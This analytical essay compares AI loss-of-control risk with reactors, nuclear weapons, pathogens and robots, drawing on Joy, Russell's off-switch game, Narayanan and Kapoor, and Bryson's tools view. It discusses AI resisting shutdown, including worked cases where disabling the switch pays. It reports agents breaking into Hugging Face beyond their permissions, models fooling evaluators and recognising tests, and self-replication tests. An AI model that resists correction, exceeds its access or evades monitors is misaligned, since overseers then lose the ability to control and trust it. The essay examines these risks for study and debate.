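3. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, but knowledge alone would be enough to build and use the new technologies.
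4. Therefore an accident, or a few malicious people, could cause destruction that used to require a state.

Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and had seen programs multiply out of control. He thought the worst they could do was disable a machine or a network, and he was more afraid of things that could copy themselves in the physical world. His most extreme case came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial bacteria that spread like pollen and reduced all life to dust within days. Joy also expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought it would be "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a species of them.

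Joy's third premise is only partly right about AI. It is more accurate about who can use a dangerous system than about who can build one, because training a leading model takes scarce chips as well as knowledge, while running a published one takes far less.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, disputed the second premise. They argued that nothing copies itself unaided, because every replicator depends on surroundings that feed it and do not destroy it. They gave the example of an Australasian seaweed that escaped through aquarium outlet pipes and spread across the sea floor off France and California, which it could do only because it had found a favourable place without predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of hosts. Artificial replicators would be more fragile still, they argued, quoting the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who said that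 such systems work only in carefully controlled artificial environments.

Society is part of those surroundings too. People can organise against an invader, which other seaweeds can't do. They have limited the spread of disease with hygiene rules and compulsory reporting, and they can send out the repair for a computer virus over the same network that spread the virus. If everything else fails, the owner of a computer can disconnect it.

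Brown and Duguid thought that Joy, like the economist Thomas Malthus, had projected growth without accounting for how people would respond to it. Malthus argued around 1800 that population would outgrow the food supply. By his arithmetic, there would be 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. The population actually grew about sixfold and food production kept pace, partly because farming improved and families became smaller.

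This reply works well against Drexler's artificial bacteria, which nobody has built, but less well against software. Merkle's machines would have needed a special environment, but an AI agent runs on ordinary computers, which people have already installed, powered and connected all over the world. The remaining obstacles are mostly practical, such as renting enough computing power and passing identity checks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model succeeded on tests of such skills less than 5% of the time in early 2023, and that two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. It also found that these models would still be unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions.

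Brown and Duguid also argued that robots could not learn in any significant way and had less common sense than a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, where experts collectively gave the possibility that robots would eventually displace people a zero on a scale from zero to five. That part of their case depended on what machines could do at the time and has weakened since, but their point about surroundings doesn't depend on it.

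In a 2008 reply to Joy, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that Joy's reasoning about robots failed, and that people should fear what some humans might do with robots, rather than the robots themselves. He also remarked that after more than fifty years of effort nobody had built a machine that could converse like a sharp toddler. His case did not depend on this remark, which has aged less well than his main point. But his main point assumes that whoever uses a robot can direct it, and the second argument is about why users might not be able to.

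### The argument from agency

Wiener warned in 1960 that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later developed this into a general argument:

1. Some AI systems choose their actions according to how well they expect them to serve a goal.
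2. A system that is off can do nothing more for its goal, whatever the goal is.
3. Such a system therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.
4. The more capable the system is, the more ways it can find to avoid shutdown.
5. Developers cannot yet make sure that a system's goal is the one they intended.
6. Therefore a capable system with the wrong goal may resist correction when people most need to correct it.

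Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so the task gives it a reason to keep running, even without any enjoyment of life. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to other things that would help with almost any goal, such as acquiring money and computing power or preventing anyone from changing the goal.

Experiments support the fifth premise. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system can acquire the wrong goal. The developer may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also generalize wrongly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the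 agent ignored it and went to the old place.

The first premise is harder to defend. Developers train a language model on text and then reward it for successful attempts, rather than writing a goal into it. An agent built this way may stop when told to because training has made stopping its usual response, without weighing what it would lose. The argument applies more strongly to systems that developers reward for finishing long tasks despite obstacles, and many developers want to build such systems.

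### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) uses a simple game to analyse when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot considering an action can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or press the switch. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

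Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows a good action and stops a bad one.

Because the person has information the robot lacks, the robot does best by deferring, and the off switch is valuable by the robot's own standards.

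Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring is worth 5 when the error rate is 0.1 and 2 when it is 0.4. Acting at once is also worth 2, so the robot does better by disabling the switch when the error rate is above 0.4.

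In this example, 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9 and deferring would be worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so deferring would be the worse choice if the person erred more than 5% of the time. A completely certain robot would have a reason to bypass anyone who ever made a mistake. The robot has a reason to defer only while it expects the person's judgement to be better than its own. That is reassuring if the machine is clumsy, but much less so if it is very capable or merely overconfident.

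A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person chooses wrongly nearly half the time when the action is worth plus or minus 1, about 27% of the time at 10 and less than 1% of the time at 50. If people behave this way, they will rarely fail to stop a disaster. But the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling during the accident, so relying on this assumption would be unwise.

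A machine should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. This reasoning becomes uncomfortable if a future system applies it to competent adults.

The robot in this game defers because it is uncertain about its goal. A robot that takes its goal as given treats the person at the switch as a random interruption, like lightning. If it is sure that its action is worth 10 and expects an interruption one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 on average and acting at once is worth 10, so it acts at once. An earlier group led by Nate Soares tried to solve this by adding terms to the machine's goal, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

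A machine that is uncertain about its goal may still resist being switched off if it and the person have different information. In the original game, the person knows what the machine's action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each of them observes only part of the situation. Suppose an agent has evidence that a software update is safe but cannot pass it on, while the engineer in charge knows only that such updates usually fail. The engineer would sensibly press the switch, and the agent could serve the engineer better by disabling the switch. This is a practical worry because an agent that has worked on a task for days may have read far more than its supervisors.

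These results are about ideal reasoners, so they do not predict what any existing model will do. They show that the argument from agency is too strong if it treats resistance as inevitable, since a machine with the right kind of uncertainty would accept correction. They also show that good intentions are not always enough. Developers who train models on text and rewards have no direct way to give those models the uncertainty that the robot in the game has.

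### Would a machine want power?

In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby and Oliver (2000) answered writers, including the robotics researcher Kevin Warwick, who had predicted that machines would rule people because they would be more intelligent. Whitby and Oliver pointed out that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies, so intelligence does not automatically bring power. They also noticed that most of these writers never explained why machines would want to dominate anyone. The writers may have been projecting human motives onto machines, a suspicion close to what Bryson and Kime had written about machine motives. Gaining power over people would take robots a great deal of effort, and it is fair to ask why they would bother. Somebody could program a robot to seek power, but then the problem would be the malicious person who programmed it.

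This is a good answer to Warwick, but the argument from agency doesn't depend on machines wanting to dominate. The robot that fetches coffee could resist being switched off without any hostility towards the person trying to do it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without showing any ambition to rule.

The question about effort is a better objection. Resisting shutdown makes sense only if the machine gains more from continuing than it risks by resisting. An agent with a short task would gain little, but one with a task lasting months could gain much more, and would risk less if nobody was likely to notice. Whitby and Oliver therefore give a reason to think that most machines would not seek power most of the time, but they do not show that none ever would.

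### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They describe loss of control as a two-step process. Greater capability must first give AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and that power must then escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure powerful systems have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step.

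They propose to do it with ordinary methods from engineering and computer security. An operator can give a system only the permissions its task requires, make its actions reversible, and add a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can check the work of more capable ones. In reactor control, one of their examples, some steps have to happen faster than a person can react, so engineers built narrow automatic systems for those steps and left people in charge of the whole. They also think comparing AI with unaided people is misleading, since people can use AI too.

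The attack on Hugging Face partly supports them, because OpenAI could probably have prevented it with better monitoring, without solving any deep problem about machine motives.

But customers want agents that can spend money, send messages and run code, and an agent without permissions is of little use to them. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may come under pressure to loosen such limits when they are costly or slow to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favor better control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible for mistakes that customers see every week. But a company could go for years without losing money from a weakness that leads to a rare disaster, as the owner of the Fukushima plant did.

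A capable system may also obtain power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet. Limits on permissions therefore have to withstand a system that searches for gaps in them. A reactor's containment building has to withstand pressure and heat, which is difficult but doesn't involve that kind of search.

Finally, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, if the disruption is severe enough. If a program crippled the computers of a country's banks and hospitals, the people running them would lose control even though the program could not run a bank or a hospital itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's general remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from unexpected harm. It would help here even if limits on the machine's power had failed.

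People can probably prevent capable machines from gaining power, but organisations would have to apply the safeguards consistently for years, even when these are expensive and nothing seems to be going wrong. Two of the three major reactor accidents happened because organisations failed to do this, and AI companies have so far had less practice than the nuclear industry.

### Is catastrophic misalignment "speculative"?

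Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if it may really be zero and research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers estimated a 2% chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. Unless it was deflected, the asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements could settle the question, as they later did. By contrast, if an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, further study will not remove much of the uncertainty, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee.

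Narayanan and Kapoor think this risk may be zero because of how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources. They reply that nobody would let such a system make important decisions until it had proved itself on less important ones. If a robot sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. They treat deception, where a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to, as an engineering problem. They say defenders can detect it by examining the inside of a system and by using other AI systems.

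Knowing which kind of uncertainty a risk involves is useful, but it does not show how large the risk is. The asteroid was a speculative risk, and astronomers still had good reason to track it while the probability was 2%. The asteroid is also an imperfect comparison for AI. It stays on its course while astronomers measure it, whereas AI systems change every few months, so research might show that this year's models could not cause a catastrophe and leave next year's in doubt. The risk from AI also depends partly on what people decide to build and what access they give it, so part of the uncertainty is closer to the uncertainty about nuclear war.

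Extending trust gradually is a good way to filter out systems that fail openly. It works less well if a system behaves differently when it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The filter can also fail during the testing itself, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives good grounds for expecting that most badly misaligned systems will never get important jobs, but weaker grounds for expecting that none of them will do serious harm while they are earning trust.

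### Five technologies compared

The table compares the technologies on the properties that matter most for losing and regaining control. It includes nuclear weapons because Joy's argument is about them, although they belong with attacks rather than accidents.

| | Copies itself? | Adapts to countermeasures? | Can people reverse it? | Can people detect it? | Known physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
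| Reactor | No; the chain reaction multiplies only inside the fuel | No | They can stop the reaction, but contamination can last for decades | Usually quickly, because instruments detect radiation far away | Well understood |
| Nuclear weapon | No | No, though its owners can | Not after it explodes; states can dismantle unused ones | An explosion is obvious, a hidden warhead is not | Well understood |
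| Pathogen | Yes, in living hosts | Yes, by evolving | Sometimes, if they act early | Often late, because early symptoms look ordinary | Needs hosts; spread is partly predictable |
| Industrial robot | No | No | They can cut the power, but not undo an injury | Usually at once | Reach, speed and force |
| AI agent | Partly, in tests | Yes, by planning | Easily on the developer's computers, perhaps never once copies have spread | Sometimes late; OpenAI took eight days in July 2026 | Needs chips and electricity; nobody can calculate what it will be able to do |

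Of the dangers compared here, only pathogens and AI agents can both copy themselves and adapt, but pathogens can't plan. A virus mutates at random, and the variants that spread better become more common. It can't prepare for a vaccine it hasn't encountered, or accept a loss now for a larger gain later. An AI agent can do both. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mostly because of a check they expected but had not yet encountered.

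Planning can also make an agent easier to investigate. Investigators could read the reasoning that OpenAI's agents wrote down, whereas a virus leaves no such record. This advantage lasts only while models keep writing down the reasoning that leads to their actions.

An AI agent is one of the easiest things in the table to stop while all its copies are on its developer's computers, and one of the hardest once copies have left. Much of what makes AI agents a different kind of danger therefore depends on whether developers can keep model weights from leaving their computers.

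Physical limits matter because they let people rule out some disasters in advance. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and Edward Teller, who had raised the problem, later dismissed the possibility altogether. AI developers have no theory that would let them rule out a disaster with a similar calculation.

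### What makes a danger decisive?

Someone who says that loss of control is the decisive difference might mean that it has the worst possible outcome, is the most likely source of harm, or is the hardest to repair. These three meanings lead to different rankings of the risks.

Ordinary harm is the easiest of these to count. Factory robots have killed more people than rogue AI agents are known to have, and coal smoke has killed far more than either. A government that wanted to save as many lives as possible this year would have little reason to start by preventing loss of control.

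The harm that is hardest to repair is not always the worst. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that people could lose control permanently without going extinct, and might instead live indefinitely in a society where they had little say. The meltdowns at Fukushima were a catastrophe for the region, but people brought the plant back under control, whereas nobody could recall the comparatively mild 1977 influenza virus. If dangers are ranked by how hard it is to regain control, AI agents and contagious pathogens both rank above reactors, because copies that have spread widely may be impossible to recall.

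The worst outcome is the most disputed of the three. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will use them. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but posed no immediate risk of loss of control, because they could not combine these abilities reliably over long periods in the real world.

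That was in February 2026, and events have already weakened part of the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, but five months later hundreds of agents worked around obstacles for days and broke into another company. Bengio and colleagues also reported that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled every seven months since 2019, while METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The gap between laboratory tests and real use is therefore smaller than it was, although the break-in was not a loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' definition.

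Bengio and colleagues give no probability, but other researchers have collected estimates, which vary widely. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about risks up to 2100. The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, AI about 2% and engineered pathogens 0.8%. For human extinction, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance, nuclear weapons 0.07% and engineered pathogens 0.01%. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

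The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first for mass death and AI first for extinction, which shows why "most dangerous" needs a definition. The specialists may know more about AI, but people who think a risk is large are also more likely to make a career of studying it. All these forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, since a disaster can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen. Different people answered the two versions, but the wording probably influenced them. The survey shows that many AI researchers take the possibility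 seriously, but the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight. Estimates differed at least as much in 2000, when Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30% for human extinction from all causes and the roboticists at MIT put the chance of displacement by robots at zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor think other risks from AI matter far more, including mass surveillance, inequality, the erosion of democracy and the concentration of power. They don't expect these risks to end humanity, but rank them higher because the harm would come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, as they have with earlier technologies, and doesn't depend on machines going rogue.

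Better control over AI would not remove this danger. The passage Joy quoted about dependence on machines, by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, also considers a future in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. Kaczynski's crimes are no reason to ignore this possibility, and an AI system that perfectly obeyed its owner would make it easier to bring about.

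Misuse and loss of control also overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Many of the same defences would help in either case, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better computer security and sturdier infrastructure protect against both malicious users and misaligned systems.

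Other defences involve a trade-off. Confining the most capable models to a few closely guarded companies would make it harder for copies to spread, but it would also give those companies more power. Someone who ranks loss of control first may accept that, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it would make the more important problem worse. Brown and Duguid use a historical example to warn against accepting too much harm to prevent a predicted disaster. Malthus's forecast of a disaster that never came helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain, which caused people to suffer.

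## What is the case for treating robots as tools?

Worrying about a disaster that never comes can also distract people from harm that is already happening. Bryson and Kime argued this in 1998, when some well-known researchers expected intelligent machines to take over all the important decisions and then conclude that humanity was not worth supporting. They replied that such predictions come from mistaking machines for something like ourselves. Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, developed this reply into a general case for treating robots as tools.

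### The argument step by step

The case runs through the two joint papers, of 1998 and 2011, and a chapter that Bryson wrote alone in 2010:

1. People design, build and own robots. They also determine what goals robots have, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn.
2. People over-identify with machines that use language or seem to reason, which means that they see more of themselves in the machines than is there.
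3. Treating a machine as a person misplaces responsibility and wastes time, money and care.
4. The real danger, as with any other artefact, is that the people in control will be careless or malicious.
5. Therefore people should build, sell and use robots as tools, and check them as carefully as other critical equipment.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) defines a robot as any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action, which includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. She argues that a robot exists only because somebody decided to make it, however indirectly it acquires its goals.

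She became interested in over-identification while working on a humanoid robot at MIT in the 1990s, as she told Molinsky in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of his podcast about science fiction. The robot had a head and torso but no arms, and it did not work. People passing by still told her it would be unethical to unplug it.

Bryson and Kime, in *Just an Artifact*, trace this reaction to the way people define themselves. Other animals are the things most like humans, so people define themselves by what animals lack, such as language, mathematics and reason. A machine with one of these abilities then seems human, even though it has none of the emotional and bodily life that humans share with other animals. Bryson and Kime acknowledged in 1998 that their paper was mostly speculative, and colleagues' remarks about one robot are weak evidence. But if language triggers the reaction, the reaction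 should be stronger with today's chatbots than it was with that robot, a torso that didn't speak.

Bryson and Kime argue that a property can matter morally in people without having the same consequences in a machine. Their example is consciousness, which many people think would make it wrong to unplug a computer. If consciousness is defined very simply, as keeping a record of one's own state, a conscious program is the safest kind to unplug, because its owner can restart it exactly where it stopped. They don't claim that this definition is adequate.

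Bryson argues that over-identifying with robots is harmful partly because it takes time and attention, and people can keep up only so many relationships. She allows that it can also do good, because isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog and some might also benefit from a robot. She worries more about institutions. According to Bryson's overview of her work, by 2008 the United States had about 9,000 robots in Iraq, more than its allies had troops there, and some researchers wanted to make military robots ethical. She objected that a commander who can blame a robot escapes responsibility for giving it a gun.

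Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station. If a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to arrange a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The company no longer offers the help a reasonable employee would give, only what its machines can do. This can happen even if nobody at the station believes the ticket machine is a person, so the example shows that automation can dilute responsibility without over-identification.

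### Deep Blue and the audit

The human mixture of intelligence, ambition and love is partly an accident of evolution, and a machine can have one of these traits without the others. Bryson and Kime point out that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no representation of power or human society, except perhaps in the values it gave to chess pieces and positions. People expect an intelligent machine to want power because humans are the only intelligent beings they know well, and humans often want it.

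This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings ambition. It doesn't answer the argument from agency, in which a machine resists being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. Deep Blue couldn't resist being switched off, but only because it could consider no actions other than chess moves. An AI agent that can run commands on a computer can choose from many more actions, some of which may affect the software that monitors it.

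Bryson and Kime partly allow for this. They note that a programmer can make a system prefer whatever brings it more resources, and that the internet worm stopped other programs without intending to, just as a bomb destroys a city without intending to. So a machine without ambition may still be dangerous. They advise against fearing a system's motives or trusting its common sense.

In 1998 they recommended that people put this into practice by regularly auditing programs whose behaviour is not fully predictable, and perhaps also by monitoring them with other programs of a substantially different design. They took the second precaution from crewed space flight. On the Space Shuttle, four computers ran the same main software, while a fifth held a backup program that a separate team had written, so that one programming mistake would not disable all five. Nuclear engineers make their barriers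 different from one another for the same reason.

They also describe how credit card companies use machine learning to look for theft. The program flags unusual spending and may block the card, but an employee then phones the customer. Nobody goes to jail on the basis of its output alone.

OpenAI fell short of this old standard when it left its monitor off during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. However, the credit card example only partly applies to AI agents. At a minute each, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Human auditors therefore depend on other machines to select what they read, and somebody has to audit those machines too.

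### Why "slaves"?

The 1998 paper attracted little attention, so Bryson gave the 2010 chapter a title that people would notice. She argues that people should build and sell robots, and treat them in law, as slaves rather than as companions of equal standing. By "slaves" she means owned servants, not owned human beings. Having servants is useful if it dehumanises nobody. In a set of British villages between 1574 and 1821, about 30% of households had them. A robot could do such work and would have no plans of its own to give up.

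Bryson argues that nobody should manufacture a person, because a manufacturer will own whatever it makes and owning a person is wrong. Many readers took the title to mean almost the opposite, that a robot could be a person and that its owner could mistreat it anyway. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) applies her argument to the robots in the film *Blade Runner*. She regards them as modified human clones, so she thinks owning them would be unethical.

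In the same post she concedes that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history, and says she no longer uses the line in talks. In a 2021 update she adds that electrical engineers had long called one device the master and another the slave, and were reconsidering those terms too.

Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, has an objection that better wording would not remove. He told Molinsky that treating a thing like a slave would have side effects on the owner, whether or not the thing was conscious. Slaveholders also called the people they owned less than human, while depending on their humanity every day. Bryson's comparison of robots with cars and sofas only partly answers this objection. Owning a sofa doesn't make people cruel, but a sofa can't talk or ask its owner to stop, as a robot might. Hampton's worry is a good reason to avoid machines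 that imitate a submissive person, and Bryson also advises against making robots look human when it is avoidable.

### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and the other for arts and humanities, brought experts together to discuss robots. The experts drafted five rules, which went online in 2011. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted them with a commentary.

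| Principle | What it requires of people |
|---|---|
| 1. Robots are multi-use tools | Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security |
| 2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents | Designers and operators should keep robots within existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as practicable |
| 3. Robots are products | Makers should use design processes that ensure safety and security |
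| 4. Robots are manufactured artefacts | Makers should not exploit vulnerable users with an illusion of emotions, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent |
| 5. Some person is legally responsible for each robot | Anyone should be able to find out who that person is |

The first three correct the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. Boden and colleagues object that no robot could know every way a person might come to harm. They also think the laws should address the people who design and use robots, because those people can be subjects of law and robots can't.

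According to the commentary, both designers and users are responsible for what a robot does. Designers have to anticipate how a robot might learn and change, and build in safeguards such as off-switches. Users are responsible for making a robot do things its designers did not foresee, and a parent who buys a robot for a child may have to supervise. When design faults and a user's modifications combine to cause an accident, the designer and the user can share the liability.

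Boden and colleagues suggest implementing the fifth rule with a register like the British one for cars. They also considered using dogs as a model, which had no such register, but preferred cars because victims may want both to stop the robot and to claim compensation. They deleted a phrase that would have let makers and owners equip a robot to defend itself, for example by giving thieves electric shocks.

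*The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) describes the compromises behind the principles. Most participants wanted to rule out killing by robots altogether, but armies already used robots, and the group did not want to open with a rule that everyone knew to be false. The research councils feared that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The principles were therefore partly meant to reassure the public, which is a reason for caution about the claim that robots are products like any other. They are not legally binding, but a British standard on the ethical design of robots incorporated them in 2016.

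A register might have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents had attacked it. But unlike a car with a number plate, an agent that breaks into a server may leave nothing that identifies its owner. For software, the fifth rule therefore requires records and identification that someone can check even when the agent has entered a system it should not be in.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raises the harder problem that if people are responsible agents and robots are not, putting a robot in a person's job removes a responsible agent. A nurse who notices that a prescribed dose would kill the patient can refuse to give it, and would be to blame for not refusing. If a machine gives the dose, the blame falls on someone further away, who may not have known about it. Naming an owner makes sure that someone is held accountable afterwards, but it does not replace the person who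 might have stopped the mistake.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a robot a tool may mean that people owe it nothing, that it bears no responsibility, or that it is no more dangerous than other equipment. These claims are easy to run together, but familiar examples show that they vary independently:

| | Do people owe it anything for its own sake? | Can it bear responsibility? | How much harm could it do? |
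|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | Usually little |
| Guide dog | Yes | No | Usually little |
| Competent adult | Yes | Yes | Anything from none to a great deal |
| Nuclear reactor | No | No | A great deal |

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Bryson thinks a robot bears no responsibility because people hold one another responsible through penalties. In Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), she explains that humans and other social animals hate isolation, and that humans also hate losing face or money, but an AI system has no such built-in aversion. She adds elsewhere that its builders could remove the part that suffered from a punishment. Whether people owe a robot anything depends mainly on what its builders put into it. How dangerous a robot is depends on other facts, such as how much damage it can do, whether it can spread and whether people can stop it.

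The fact that a robot is an artefact without rights or duties does not show whether its owner can keep control of it. Nuclear reactors are also artefacts without rights or duties, and people design them, own them and decide what they are for, but operators at Chernobyl still lost control of one.

When Bryson and Kime write that AI's dangers are no different from those of other artefacts, they mean the kind of danger, not the amount. Their examples of artefacts include dangerous ones, such as weapons and political systems. But they also conclude that AI calls for ethical concern "in no greater sense" than conventional technology, which sounds much more reassuring. Because they count carelessness as misuse, they can trace nearly every accident to some person's misuse. That helps to decide whom to blame, but it doesn't show how likely the accident was or whether anyone could have stopped it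 once it had begun.

Making a robot easier to discard can make it harder to control. Bryson wants builders to mass-produce robots' bodies and continuously copy each robot's memory to another site over a wireless network. Nobody would then hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building, since the owner could load the same memory into a new body. This is a sensible way to ensure that people owe the robot nothing. However, a system with copies in several places is harder to stop than a single copy, and the owner must also guard the network connection that carries its memory out of the building.

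*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's doctrinal note of January 2025, separates AI's status from its risks. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence and reserves moral responsibility for human beings, but it also takes seriously the fear that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay of the same year, also call AI a tool, but they add that people can and should remain in control of it. This is a separate claim, and it depends on their arguments about permissions, monitoring and gradual trust.

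### A tool that needs strict rules

Bryson compared AI with nuclear technology in 2021 because she was tired of hearing that projects using AI for good purposes would solve the problem of regulating it. She argued that good uses do not cancel out bad ones. Even if nuclear power plants were perfectly clean and safe, governments would still have to control nuclear weapons and try to prevent nuclear war. She also argued that good uses have hazardous by-products. A nuclear power plant produces waste, and an AI system that helps with education or security may also let its owner work out how people will vote, or who is likely to blow the whistle or start an opposition party.

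In the 2023 Carnegie interview, she argued that the comparison works because people engineer both technologies and can therefore set rules for how they make them. The climate would exist without people, whereas nuclear weapons, power plants and AI would not. She criticised proposals to model AI governance on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which, she said, scientists would write reports and politicians would have no obligation to act for decades.

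The tool view can therefore support very strict regulation, and it removes the common excuse that a machine made its own decision. However, Bryson's examples are mostly about governments and companies using AI to gain power over people, not about machines that their operators cannot stop. Rules against surveillance would do little to stop a runaway agent. Nuclear regulation covers both kinds of danger, since governments guard uranium against thieves and make plant operators show that they can cool the core. Someone who accepts Bryson's comparison has good reason to ask AI developers for both kinds of safeguard.

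### Are robots just tools?

In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) objects to describing robots as only tools. He is a psychologist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, and he discloses that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots. He agrees that most robots so far are little more than tools, but he argues that nobody knows enough about future machines to conclude from present robots what any robot must be, as the Principles of Robotics do. A robot might be both a tool and a companion, and insisting that it is only a tool hides the questions this raises.

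Prescott asks whether robots have significant psychological capacities and, separately, whether people will see them as having any. The principles deal only with robots that have none and that people see as tools. That leaves three other cases:

- People may become attached to machines that have no inner life, however obvious it is that they are machines. In an experiment from 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes, and most described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have mourned it.
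- Robots may develop a capacity to suffer while people go on treating them as equipment.
- Robots may have human-like capacities and people may recognise this, so that the two have to live alongside each other.

Bryson and Prescott agree more about attachment than they seem to. Bryson argues that people care deeply about characters in novels without being deceived, so a companion robot should not need deception either. Prescott also thinks people can respond emotionally to a machine while knowing what it is, but he doubts that transparency will determine how they behave towards it.

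They differ more over suffering. Bryson says that building a robot that suffers would be as unethical as fitting faulty brakes to a car. She does not say that such a robot is impossible, and she says the principles recommend good practice without trying to settle what is possible. This answers the charge that she has ruled out such robots by definition. But there is no agreed test for suffering, as there is for brakes, so a manufacturer might break Bryson's rule without knowing it, which is the case that worries Prescott.

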